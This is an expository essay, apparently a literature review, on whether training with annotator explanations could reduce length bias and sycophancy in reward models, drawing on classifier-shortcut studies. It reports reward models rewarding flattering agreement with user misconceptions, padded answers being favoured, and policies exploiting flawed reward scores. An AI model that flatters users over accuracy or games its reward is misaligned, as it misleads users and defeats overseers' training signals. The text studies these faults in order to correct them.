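# Do annotator explanations that helped classifiers also help reward models? Length bias, sycophancy and the limits of the analogy

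## The question and the terms it needs

Reward models are AI models that score how good an answer is. Developers train them on comparisons in which people, or other AI models, choose the better of two answers, and then use the scores to train chatbots and other assistants. Many reward models give too much credit to long answers and to answers that agree with the user. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, have shown similar faults, and researchers have sometimes reduced these by training on annotators' explanations as well as their labels. Whether this should also work on reward models depends on how similar the two cases are.

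Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe a case in which a reward model's score conflicts with a sensible written reason. They tested the reward model that the AI company Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that humans typically use ten percent of their brain. In each test, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. One answer is a curt correction, such as "I don't think that's right." The other is a persuasive paragraph that agrees with the user. The reward model scored the paragraph higher for 95 percent of the misconceptions. That figure is closer to a worst case than to an everyday rate, because the researchers sampled 4,096 drafts of each paragraph and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

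An annotator who had to write down a reason would struggle to defend the paragraph. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines for a set of comparisons that Nvidia collected. Under these guidelines, annotators should prefer the answer that challenges a false premise in the question. An annotator following them might write, "Response 1 is better. It rejects the false claim, and Response 2 argues for it." A reward model trained on this reason as well as the choice would have some indication that the choice depends on whether the claim is true.

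The agreeable paragraph was also longer than the correction, so we can't tell from the 95 percent figure which property raised its score. When the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it above the agreeable one. On the hardest misconceptions, it still scored the agreeable paragraph higher 45 percent of the time.

### Classifiers, shortcuts and explanations

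A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might mark film reviews as positive or negative after training on reviews that people have labelled. Suppose most of the training reviews that mention one popular director happen to be favourable. The classifier can then lower its error by treating the director's name as a sign of praise. It will do well on other reviews from the same collection, where the coincidence still holds, but it will misjudge a scathing review of the director's next film. The name is a shortcut, which means a cue that predicts the training label but doesn't track what the label is meant to measure.

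Every label in this example is correct. The trouble is that a label carries no information about why a review counts as positive, and the director's name fits the labels nearly as well as the reviewer's actual verdict does. Explanation supervision adds the missing information by training the model on annotators' stated reasons as well as on their labels. The reasons can take the form of highlighted words, a short written rationale, or a critique, which is a written assessment that gives the grounds for a judgment. With highlighted words the training objective might look like this:

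total loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss

The label loss measures how often and how badly the classifier gets the category wrong. The explanation loss grows when the classifier relies on words that the annotator did not mark. If the annotator highlighted "gripping" and "superbly acted" but not the director's name, the explanation loss penalizes a classifier that relies on the name, even when its answer is right. λ sets the weight of the explanation loss, and at λ = 0 the procedure is ordinary training.

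### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually learn from preference comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and says which is better. Comparisons can pick up differences that separate ratings miss. In the Nvidia data, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of the pairs whose two answers had received the same helpfulness rating. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of just over 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, and each added a justification of one or two sentences. Most preference datasets hold only the choice, so data for explanation supervision is scarce.

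The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. The reward model gives answer A a score r(A) and answer B a score r(B), and the formula converts the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of one point gives about 73 percent and a lead of three points about 95 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the probability.

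Training adjusts the scores so that the probabilities fit the annotators' choices. The usual loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the annotator chose (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023, *Loose lips sink ships*). The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two, so reducing the loss raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other.

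The formula also shows how a reward model can learn a shortcut. Suppose a model can detect only which of two answers is longer, and annotators chose the longer answer in 60 percent of the pairs. The loss is lowest when the model gives the longer answer a 60 percent probability of being chosen, which means scoring it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. This lowers the loss whatever the annotators' reasons were. A real reward model processes the whole text, and using length won't help if what it has learned about the content already accounts for the choices. Length remains an easy way to lower the loss where the model judges content poorly.

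### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs only a number. Developers typically build one from a language model by adding a single layer that converts the model's internal representation at the end of the answer into a score. The reward model's output contains no text to compare with an annotator's explanation, so explanations can only supervise it indirectly.

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form of generative reward model, which receives a question with two answers, writes a critique comparing them, and then chooses one. In these models, an annotator's critique has an obvious counterpart in the model's own critique. Even so, developers often train them by rewarding only a verdict that matches the annotator's choice. Because there are just two possible verdicts, a model can often be right for bad reasons.

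*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the causes of the French Revolution. The model picked the better answer, but its critique called both answers factually correct and praised the better answer's structure. The human critique said the losing answer contained historical inaccuracies. Training on the verdict alone would have rewarded the model's faulty critique along with its correct choice.

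### Training a policy on the scores

Developers use a reward model's scores to train a language model, called the policy, or to select among its answers. The simplest method is best-of-N, in which they draw N answers from the policy, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the version that Shen and colleagues and many others use, the policy maximizes the average of

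r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π(answer) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer and π₀(answer) is the probability under the original model, before this stage of training. The second term is a penalty for drift. It holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and a larger β holds it more tightly.

Optimization pressure is how strongly these procedures select or train for high reward. It rises with a larger N, a smaller β or a longer training run. A reward model that gives slightly too much reward for some feature may do little harm at low pressure, when the policy's answers have changed little. At high pressure, the answers can shift further toward that feature.

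### Length bias and sycophancy

Length bias is a reward model's preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. Some preference for length is justified, because annotators often have good reason to choose the longer answer. In a sample about photosynthesis from the Nvidia guidelines, the reasons given for slightly preferring the longer of two correct answers include its style, formatting and additional facts. Under the same guidelines, annotators should penalize unnecessary verbosity and choose the shorter answer when two are otherwise tied.

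*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated length by having a language model make answers longer while changing as little else as possible. One example starts with the sentence "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The padded version makes the same three points in a sentence several times as long, using phrases like "muscular fortification" and "cardiovascular system functionality". It also adds a recommended 30 minutes a day, which shows how hard it is to add words without adding content. Across 100 questions from real users, four reward models favoured the longer version 60.1 percent of the time on average, while the majority of human judges favoured it 33.7 percent of the time.

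Reward models can be biased towards or against longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, before and after lengthening the correct answers without making them wrong. An older model was more likely to pick the correct answer when that answer was longer. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were less likely to pick it. A remedy for length bias therefore has to do more than raise the scores of shorter answers.

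Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Fein and colleagues tested a narrow form of it, in which the user suggests an answer to a factual or mathematical question. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it on between 24 and 63 percent of the questions they had got right without a suggestion, so ignorance is a poor explanation. The test does not cover flattery, or deference on matters of opinion, where the right score is harder to determine.

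### The argument for transfer

The case for expecting explanations to help reward models has three premises.

1. Length bias and sycophancy are shortcuts.
2. Training on explanations reduced classifiers' reliance on shortcuts.
3. Developers train reward models, in the relevant respects, as they train classifiers.

So training on explanations should reduce length bias and sycophancy in reward models.

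Researchers who study reward models often assume premise 1. Shen and colleagues call the preference for length a "shortcut". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how policies exploit flawed scores, groups verbosity and sycophancy together as surface features that correlate with high scores but do not cause real success at the task. Premise 2 rests on experiments with text classifiers, whose results were favourable often enough to make the analogy worth examining. Premise 3 is supported by the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a scalar reward model is in effect a classifier that sorts pairs of answers into two categories, "A is better" and "B is better". The words "in the relevant respects" are important because two models can share a loss function and still differ in where their labels come from and in how their outputs are used.

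Three objections bear on different parts of this argument.

**Length is partly informative.** A longer answer may have more steps, more caveats or more of the facts the user needed. To that extent, length tracks what the annotators' choices are meant to measure, unlike the director's name in the film reviews. This is an objection to premise 1 for length bias.

**Annotators have biases of their own.** If annotators sometimes chose the agreeable answer because it was agreeable, the labels contain a bias, meaning a systematic gap between what annotators chose and what the labels should record. A reward model that favours agreement has then learned its labels faithfully, whereas the film classifier relied on a shortcut even though its labels were correct. This objection challenges premise 1 for sycophancy, and it also challenges the step from premise 2 to the conclusion, because the annotators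 who made the biased choices would also write the explanations.

**Policies optimize against reward models.** A policy in training shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of answer that no annotator compared or explained. By contrast, most classifiers sort inputs that do not change in response to the classifier. Film critics, for example, do not rewrite their reviews to suit the software that labels them. This difference is an objection to premise 3. It applies to both biases, and would hold even if length carried no information and every annotator judged perfectly.

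## What annotator explanations did for classifiers

Premise 2 is that training on explanations reduced classifiers' reliance on shortcuts. Some of the experiments behind it tested the classifier on examples from the same collection as its training data, where shortcuts still work. A gain on such a test shows that the classifier learned the task better, though it may still rely on a shortcut. Other experiments used test examples on which the shortcut fails, and only these directly test the premise.

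Besides highlighted words and written reasons, researchers have used marks on inputs that should not influence the label. Most of the experiments date from before 2025 and used models far weaker than today's, so their numbers may not predict what current models would do.

### Highlighted words

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight the words and phrases in film reviews that indicated that someone should see or avoid the film. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews this way, averaging 8.55 phrases per review.

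The classifier was a support vector machine. It gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. Ordinary training looks for small weights that put positive reviews at +1 or higher and negative reviews at −1 or lower. The highlights add further requirements:

1. Take a positive review x and delete one highlighted phrase, such as "superbly acted". Call the shortened copy v.
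2. Require the original to score higher than the copy by at least a margin μ, so that score(x) − score(v) ≥ μ.
3. Do the same for every highlighted phrase. For negative reviews, require the original to score lower than the copy.
4. Allow training to break any of these requirements at a cost, because some highlights will be poor.

Since the score is a sum, the scores of x and v differ only because of the deleted words. The requirement therefore sets a minimum weight for the highlighted phrase, but it doesn't rule out a weight on the director's name. Training discourages that weight only indirectly, because it also keeps the weights small, and a weight on the name helps less once "superbly acted" accounts for the label.

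The highlights raised the classifier's accuracy on 200 unseen reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, which removed about a third of the errors. Three of the four annotators took about twice as long to label and highlight a review as to label it alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so this result is evidence that highlights help a classifier learn, but not that they remove shortcuts.

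### A penalty on inputs marked irrelevant

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) took the opposite approach and marked the parts of the input that should not affect the label. Their method works for any model whose output changes smoothly with its input, including neural networks. It uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in one input feature, such as the brightness of a pixel.

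For each training example n and input feature d, an annotation A(n,d) equals 1 if the feature is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimizes this loss:

L = −Σ y(n,k) log p(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log p(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σ θ(i)²

The term with y(n,k) is the usual label loss, where y(n,k) is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and p(n,k) is the classifier's predicted probability for that class.

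The term with λ₁ is the explanation loss. It uses the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes, with respect to each input feature x(n,d). Multiplying by A(n,d) removes the gradient for features the annotator left unmarked. Squaring the rest makes sensitivity in either direction add to the loss. With λ₁ at 1,000, the value in most of the experiments, a gradient of 0.1 at one marked pixel adds 10 to the loss. The last term is a standard penalty on large model parameters θ(i) and does not involve the explanations.

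The researchers decided against rewarding large gradients at relevant features because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and because they should be small when an example lies far from the boundary between two classes.

Their main test used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square added to a corner of each. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6 percent on the training images but only 55 percent on the test images. The same network scored 96 percent on digits without squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy on the test images returned to that 96 percent baseline. This is direct evidence for premise 2, because the square's shade did not help predict the digit in the test images.

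In a simpler task, two different rules separated the classes equally well, and networks consistently learned the same one. Penalizing the network for relying on the pixels behind that rule made it learn the other. As few as 50 annotated examples, or 0.2 percent of the data, could cause this switch if every training step included some of them.

One practical difficulty with the method is choosing λ₁. Developers normally choose such a setting by checking accuracy on held-out data, but data from the same source contains the same shortcut, so a classifier that relies on it will score higher. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez recommend raising λ₁ until the label loss and the explanation loss are about equal in size. If λ₁ is much too large, the classifier does no better than guessing. The other difficulty is that the annotator must be able to mark the shortcut in the input. This is possible for a grey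 square, which occupies particular pixels, or a director's name, which occupies particular words, but the length of a text has no location within it.

### Written reasons

Written explanations don't have to point to a specific place in the text. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, trained language models to write a short explanation and then the label. In one example, the model must decide whether "There are children present" follows from a description of children smiling at a camera. The human annotator's explanation is that the children must be present to be seen smiling, and the label "True" follows it.

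The researchers created shortcuts by filtering the data. For the length cue, they selected 500 positive training examples that were all longer than the median and 500 negative ones that were all shorter. Length then predicted the label perfectly in training, but not in the test set, which followed the original distribution. They did the same with the tense of the first verb, whether the first noun was plural, and whether the text belonged to a cluster that a computer had formed from similar texts. People would struggle to notice this last cue.

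The table shows the percentage accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 on four tasks. The first number in each cell is for training on labels alone, and the second is for training on labels and explanations.

| Task | No planted cue | Length cue | Average of four cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this claim true? | 84.2 / 85.0 | 60.4 / 80.2 | 69.1 / 79.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? | 91.6 / 89.2 | 69.8 / 76.2 | 71.4 / 84.4 |
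| Which of two sentences is more plausible? | 97.0 / 95.6 | 91.4 / 89.4 | 91.9 / 91.7 |
| Is this post offensive? | 79.0 / 75.0 | 50.4 / 53.4 | 67.9 / 70.4 |

Explanations greatly reduced the damage from the length cue on factual claims, where the correlation between the model's predictions and input length fell from 0.85 to 0.33. They did little on offensive posts, where accuracy with the length cue stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing and the correlation with length fell only from 0.77 to 0.67. In the task closest in form to a preference comparison, choosing between two sentences, the model trained on labels alone barely relied on the planted cues, and explanations gave no benefit on average.

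These shortcuts were also unusually strong. In a follow-up on the sentence-pair task with the cluster cue, Ludan and colleagues varied the correlation between cue and label, and explanations started to help only when it exceeded about 0.8. With balanced classes, a correlation of 0.8 means the cue matches the label in 90 percent of examples. If annotators choose the longer answer in 60 percent of comparisons, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the correlation is only 0.2. Explanations may therefore not help against weaker biases, though the follow-up tested only one cue on one task and the threshold may well differ elsewhere.

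To test how much of the benefit came from the content of the explanations, Ludan and colleagues shuffled them among examples with the same label, so that they no longer related to their inputs. On the two tasks where explanations had helped most, the shuffled ones still raised accuracy by 2.85 points, compared with 10.25 for the real ones. Most of the gain therefore depended on relevant reasons, but roughly a quarter did not. They suggest that having to write any explanation may distract the model from the cue.

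Explanations written by GPT-3 worked almost as well as human ones. The researchers started from ten human explanations and had the model write the rest. The gain was 8.3 points on factual claims, compared with 10.0 for human explanations, and 10.1 on sentence pairs, compared with 13.1. This could make explanations cheaper to collect, but the model was given the correct label each time and only had to find a reason for it.

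Larger models benefited more. Explanations added an average of 6.9 points across tasks and cues for the largest version of GPT-3, and 1.8 for the smallest. Without a planted cue, they lowered the smallest version's score by 13.2 points and the largest's by 1.75. Ludan and colleagues think the smaller models did worse because they wrote worse explanations, and because training had to improve the explanation as well as the label.

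### When rationales increased reliance on shortcuts

A year earlier, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) had reached a less favourable result in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They trained more than 700 models, starting from six models with 140 to 774 million parameters, to give a label and then a written rationale. One task was again to judge how two sentences relate, using 1,000 to 100,000 training examples. The other was to answer multiple-choice common-sense questions.

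The shortcuts in this study occurred naturally in the data. For example, the word "sleeping" was associated with the label "contradiction", and high word overlap between the two sentences with "entailment", meaning that one follows from the other. The researchers selected test examples where such associations give the wrong answer. They also used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that other researchers had written to catch models relying on word overlap and similar shortcuts.

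With little training data, rationales helped several of the models on sentence pairs. One of the larger models, BART-large, scored 73.8 percent on the selected hard examples after training on 1,000 labelled pairs, and rationales added 2.0 points. Shuffled rationales lowered the score by 2.5 points, although the standard error was 1.6. With more data, rationales often hurt instead, and every model except BART-large got worse on at least some of the tests for shortcuts. Results on the common-sense questions were more mixed, but rationales again tended to hurt when there was more data, and larger models tended to do better than smaller ones of the same family.

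The two studies are compatible. Ludan and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples, and Ross, Peters and Marasović also found most of their gains at that size. Ludan and colleagues also planted cues that perfectly predicted the label, and they put the explanation before the label. When the label comes first, the explanation can improve it only by changing the model's parameters during training.

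Ross, Peters and Marasović also compared kinds of rationale on the common-sense questions. With 1,000 examples, rationales explaining why the right answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points. Rationales explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points, and combining both kinds lowered it by 1.7. The researchers shortened the longer rationales to rule out length as the cause, and still found a loss. They suggest that rationales work better when they stay close to the subject of the correct answer. Critiques of two competing answers usually discuss the loser's faults, so adding more explanation to them may not help.

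Training on highlighted words could also fail to remove a shortcut. In *REFER* (2023), Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained one model to select the most important words in a pair of sentences and another to predict the label from them. When they added training on human highlights, along with loss terms that tie the prediction to the selected words, the match with human highlights rose from 0.25 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Accuracy on HANS fell slightly, from 67.1 to 66.1 percent.

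By the researchers' measures, the model's predictions depended more on the selected words than before, so this was not simply a case of a model selecting the right words and then ignoring them. A likelier explanation is that highlights can't show how words relate to each other. "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", even though the two sentences contain the same words. The model can still rely on word overlap when an annotator has highlighted all the important words.

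The most troubling result for supervised highlights comes from tests with deliberately misleading text. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) studied models in which one part selects sentences from a passage and another makes a prediction from those sentences alone. In FEVER, a fact-checking task, the model decides whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. The researchers inserted a sentence that resembled the claim but had no bearing on it. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they inserted "Jason Bourne was unmarried."

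The model trained on human highlights selected the inserted sentence in about 88 percent of cases, compared with about 56 percent for the model trained without them. Training on highlights also raised the rate at which the model selected the real evidence, from 66 to 88 percent. The model apparently selected the inserted sentence more often because it had learned what evidence tends to look like, and that sentence resembled evidence.

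The effect on accuracy was smaller. Averaged over insertions at the start and the end of the passage, accuracy fell from 87.8 to 82.6 percent without human highlights and from 90.2 to 81.4 percent with them. Both models still did better than an ordinary model that read the whole passage, which fell from 90.7 to 77.9 percent. Selecting evidence before judging it therefore gave some protection, but less when the selection was trained on human highlights.

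Chen and colleagues partly fixed the problem by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into the training passages and training the model to leave them out. This cut the supervised model's selection of the misleading sentence from 88 to about 30 percent, and its loss of accuracy from 8.8 to 3.9 points. The human highlights had covered only ordinary passages, so they had given the model no practice in rejecting added text.

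### Cues that nobody has identified

A penalty on irrelevant inputs covers only the inputs that someone has marked as irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez could mark the grey squares because they had added the squares themselves. In ordinary data, a developer first has to discover the shortcut, and one obvious way is to analyze what the trained model relies on.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can detect a classifier's reliance on a spurious cue. The study recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted cue. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three kinds of analysis: a map of influential pixels, scores for human-chosen concepts,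 or a ranking of influential training images. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

Participants who knew nothing about the cue gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 4 without any analysis and 3 with each kind of analysis. They were a little more doubtful with the analysis but did not clearly reject the classifiers. Among participants who had been warned about possible cues, only those with concept scores clearly rejected the classifiers, with a median of 2. The experiment tested analyses of a model, and nobody trained a classifier on the participants' reasons. It is relevant to the step before training, because people can't mark a cue as irrelevant if they can't find it.

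More recent methods have made corrections less laborious or more effective, but they still have this dependence. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) replaces marks with pairs of examples that share a label and differ in one irrelevant attribute, such as the same digit in two colours. Each training step first adjusts the model to treat both members of a pair alike, then trains it on the labels. If the model still gives different predictions for too many pairs, the method shrinks the label step. Pairs amounting to 3 percent of the training data or less can be enough, but someone has to know which attribute to vary. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), another new method was more accurate than both ordinary training and a gradient penalty on all three datasets with spurious features, at every training size tested. This supports the older finding that explanations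 can correct a shortcut.

Written reasons are a partial exception. In the experiments by Ludan and colleagues, no annotator had mentioned the clusters of similar texts, which were chosen to be hard to notice. Even so, explanations raised accuracy on sentence pairs with this cue from 70.6 to 89.2 percent, the same accuracy as without a planted cue. Marking an input as irrelevant rules out one wrong reason, whereas a written explanation supplies the right one, which can compete with wrong reasons that nobody has thought of.

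This competition doesn't always have the desired result, as the length cue on offensive posts showed. To check the result, a developer needs test examples on which the shortcut fails, and building those usually requires knowing what the shortcut is. Ludan and colleagues could measure their success with the hidden clusters only because they had planted them. An unidentified cue might therefore weaken without anyone being able to confirm it.

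Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez describe a way to find alternative classifiers without annotations. They train a classifier, find the inputs to which it is most sensitive, and train another with a penalty for sensitivity to those inputs. On the digits with grey squares, a single repetition recovered normal accuracy, but after further repetitions the classifiers eventually used the grey squares again in some cases. An expert still has to decide which of the resulting classifiers relies on good reasons.

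### The conditions for success

Explanations reduced reliance on shortcuts in some of these experiments, so premise 2 is true in a limited form. The clearest successes shared four conditions.

1. The cue was irrelevant, meaning that it could change without changing the correct label. The shade of a grey square has no bearing on which digit an image shows. Had the shade carried some real information, the same penalty would have removed useful evidence along with the shortcut.

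2. The explainer knew the right reason. The researcher who highlighted the 1,800 film reviews worked from the correct labels. In a later paper, *Modeling Annotators* (2008), Zaidan and Eisner made this assumption explicit by treating the annotator as someone who knows the true parameters of the classifier and chooses highlights accordingly. Real annotators sometimes fall short of it. When Zaidan and colleagues had people choose the labels themselves, one annotator took "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for a positive label. Another highlighted part of the same passage in support of a negative label, which was wrong.

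3. The explanation affected how the model chose its label. The gradient penalty does this directly, because it acts on the sensitivity of the label to each marked input. Writing the explanation first gives the model a chance to base the label on it, although it does not force the model to do so. Training a model to produce convincing rationales is weaker, since a model can learn to write them while it continues to choose labels by a shortcut.

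4. Nobody had selected the test inputs to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The grey squares had random shades in the test images, and Ludan and colleagues drew their test examples from the original data. Chen and colleagues did use misleading inputs, and there human highlights made the loss of accuracy larger. Even their attack was a fairly mild one, because they constructed the sentences without reference to any particular model and did not search for those that would fool it most.

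## Length as partial evidence of quality

Explanations worked best on classifiers when the shortcut was irrelevant to the label, like the grey square in the corner of a digit image. Length is a harder case because some answers are long from padding, while others are long because they contain more of what the user needed. Training a reward model to stop giving credit for that useful extra content would make it worse.

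### Irrelevant and necessary features

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) sorts misleading features by how changing them would affect the correct label, using two probabilities from the theory of causation.

- The probability of necessity (PN) applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the correct label would change if someone replaced the feature with something else.
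- The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

Write Y(x) for the label an example would have with the feature X set to x. Then, for a label y:

PN = P(Y(not x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y)

PS = P(Y(x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y)

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are both averages over the texts in which the feature might appear. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, because a model that relies on an insufficient feature alone will make mistakes. By that standard nearly every feature of language is somewhat spurious, so PN is the main way to distinguish them. An irrelevant feature has a low PN and a low PS. A necessary feature has a high PN but a low PS, because the correct label depends on it but can't be determined from it alone.

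A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive. A sentence that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant is still praise if another director's name replaces his. The word "not", however, can determine whether one sentence contradicts another. A sentence stating that a differential will not grow contradicts one stating that it compounds to a large sum over time, and a reader who couldn't see the "not" couldn't tell whether the two conflict. But many sentences with "not" contradict nothing, so a classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds the word has learned a shortcut from a feature it does need.

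Joshi and colleagues note that length could also be a feature in this framework. But an editor can lengthen an answer by repeating a point or by supplying a missing step, and these edits have different effects on which of two answers is better. It therefore helps to treat padding and added content as separate features.

| Feature | Does replacing it often change the correct label? | Does adding it usually produce the label? | Type |
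|---|---|---|---|
| Director's name in a review | No | No | Irrelevant |
| "Not" in a contradiction | Yes | No | Necessary |
| Padding in an answer | No | No | Irrelevant |
| Useful added content | Yes | No | Necessary |

Useful content gets a "no" in the third column because an extra step won't make up for a wrong conclusion. Padding is mostly irrelevant, but Nvidia's annotation guidelines count needless verbosity against an answer, so it can decide a close comparison.

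### Balancing and deleting features

Two common remedies for shortcuts work differently on irrelevant and necessary features. Joshi and colleagues tested both remedies with the language model RoBERTa-large on the task of judging how two sentences relate. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks they added to the end of some sentences, and the necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first.

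The first remedy is to balance the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. The researchers tested whether a balanced model would treat all inputs alike by training it on one group of examples, such as pairs with high word overlap, and testing it on the other. With the exclamation marks, accuracy was about the same in both groups. With word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, although overlap had not predicted the label in training. The researchers suggest that the groups require different knowledge. The model might need to know that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same for a high-overlap pair, and that northern Canada is cold for a low-overlap one.

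Short and long answers probably also require different checks. Judging a one-line answer may mean checking a single fact, while judging a long one also means checking whether the parts are consistent and whether anything is missing. Balancing preference data by length would stop length from predicting which answer annotators preferred, but it wouldn't teach a reward model to judge both short and long answers.

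The second remedy is to delete the feature from the model's internal representation. The researchers used a method that repeatedly finds a direction in the representation that predicts the feature, and removes it. Deleting the exclamation marks hardly affected accuracy. Deleting word overlap took about 300 rounds, and by then accuracy on the hardest group of examples had dropped sharply. The model had been combining overlap with other information, such as which noun was the subject, and the deletion removed that combination too. Length may be easier to separate, since Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from reward models with little loss of accuracy.

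### Correlation is the wrong test

Developers often measure length bias by the correlation between an answer's length and its reward. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares two properties to show why a correlation can't establish that a feature is a shortcut. A feature is informative if it helps predict the label, and the label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature wouldn't change the label.

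His example is a set of short restaurant reviews, such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose reviewers in the data tend to praise pizza and criticize sushi. If α is the strength of this tendency, the share of positive pizza reviews is (1 + α)/2, or 80 percent when α is 0.6. The word "pizza" is then informative, but the label is invariant to it, because changing "pizza" to "sushi" would not turn praise into criticism.

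A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing". Then "delicious" and "wasn't" each occur as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, so neither word alone predicts the label, but changing either one would reverse it.

The correlation between length and reward can therefore be positive even when a reward model gives no credit for padding, and zero even when the model misjudges length badly. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the task. For length, that means deciding which of the extra words were useful, and an annotator who has just compared two answers is well placed to do so.

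### The first objection, premise by premise

The objection that length is partly informative can now be stated in three steps.

1. Longer answers often contain more useful content.
2. A correct reward would therefore often be higher for longer answers.
3. So "ignore length" is the wrong instruction to give a reward model.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence for premise 1. It trained policies on a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target length. On questions from the WebGPT dataset, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained policy 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent after training on an ordinary reward model. On a set of conversations, the length-only reward did slightly better than the reward model, 64 percent to 63.

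Judges' preference for long answers may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the untrained policy and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 118 for the length-trained policy, but their win rate on WebGPT was only 48 percent. The researchers think the penalty for drift stopped the length-trained policy from gaining length through repetition, so it learned to write more descriptively. The models were small by present standards, and the reward models were poor.

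Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to measure the two components of length directly. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to rise with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

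They varied desirability while keeping information mass about constant, and compared the altered answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. An answer pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, lost more often than it won. Answers filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost. They then varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers, without asking for any change in desirability. The detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones. The judge therefore favored longer answers only when the extra length added information.

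However, the judge was GPT-4, and its preference for detail may itself be a bias. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the user wanted the information. In one case from the study, about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer several hundred words long, while human judges chose a much shorter one.

People favour longer answers on average. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and AI judges across several languages, found that humans slightly preferred the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The study suggests that the longest answers may have contained gibberish because the models were weak in some of the languages. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators chose the longer answer 58 percent of the time in a set of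 comparisons that Anthropic collected. It adds that people tend to want detail in summaries and in answers to open-ended questions, and that users sometimes ask for a long answer.

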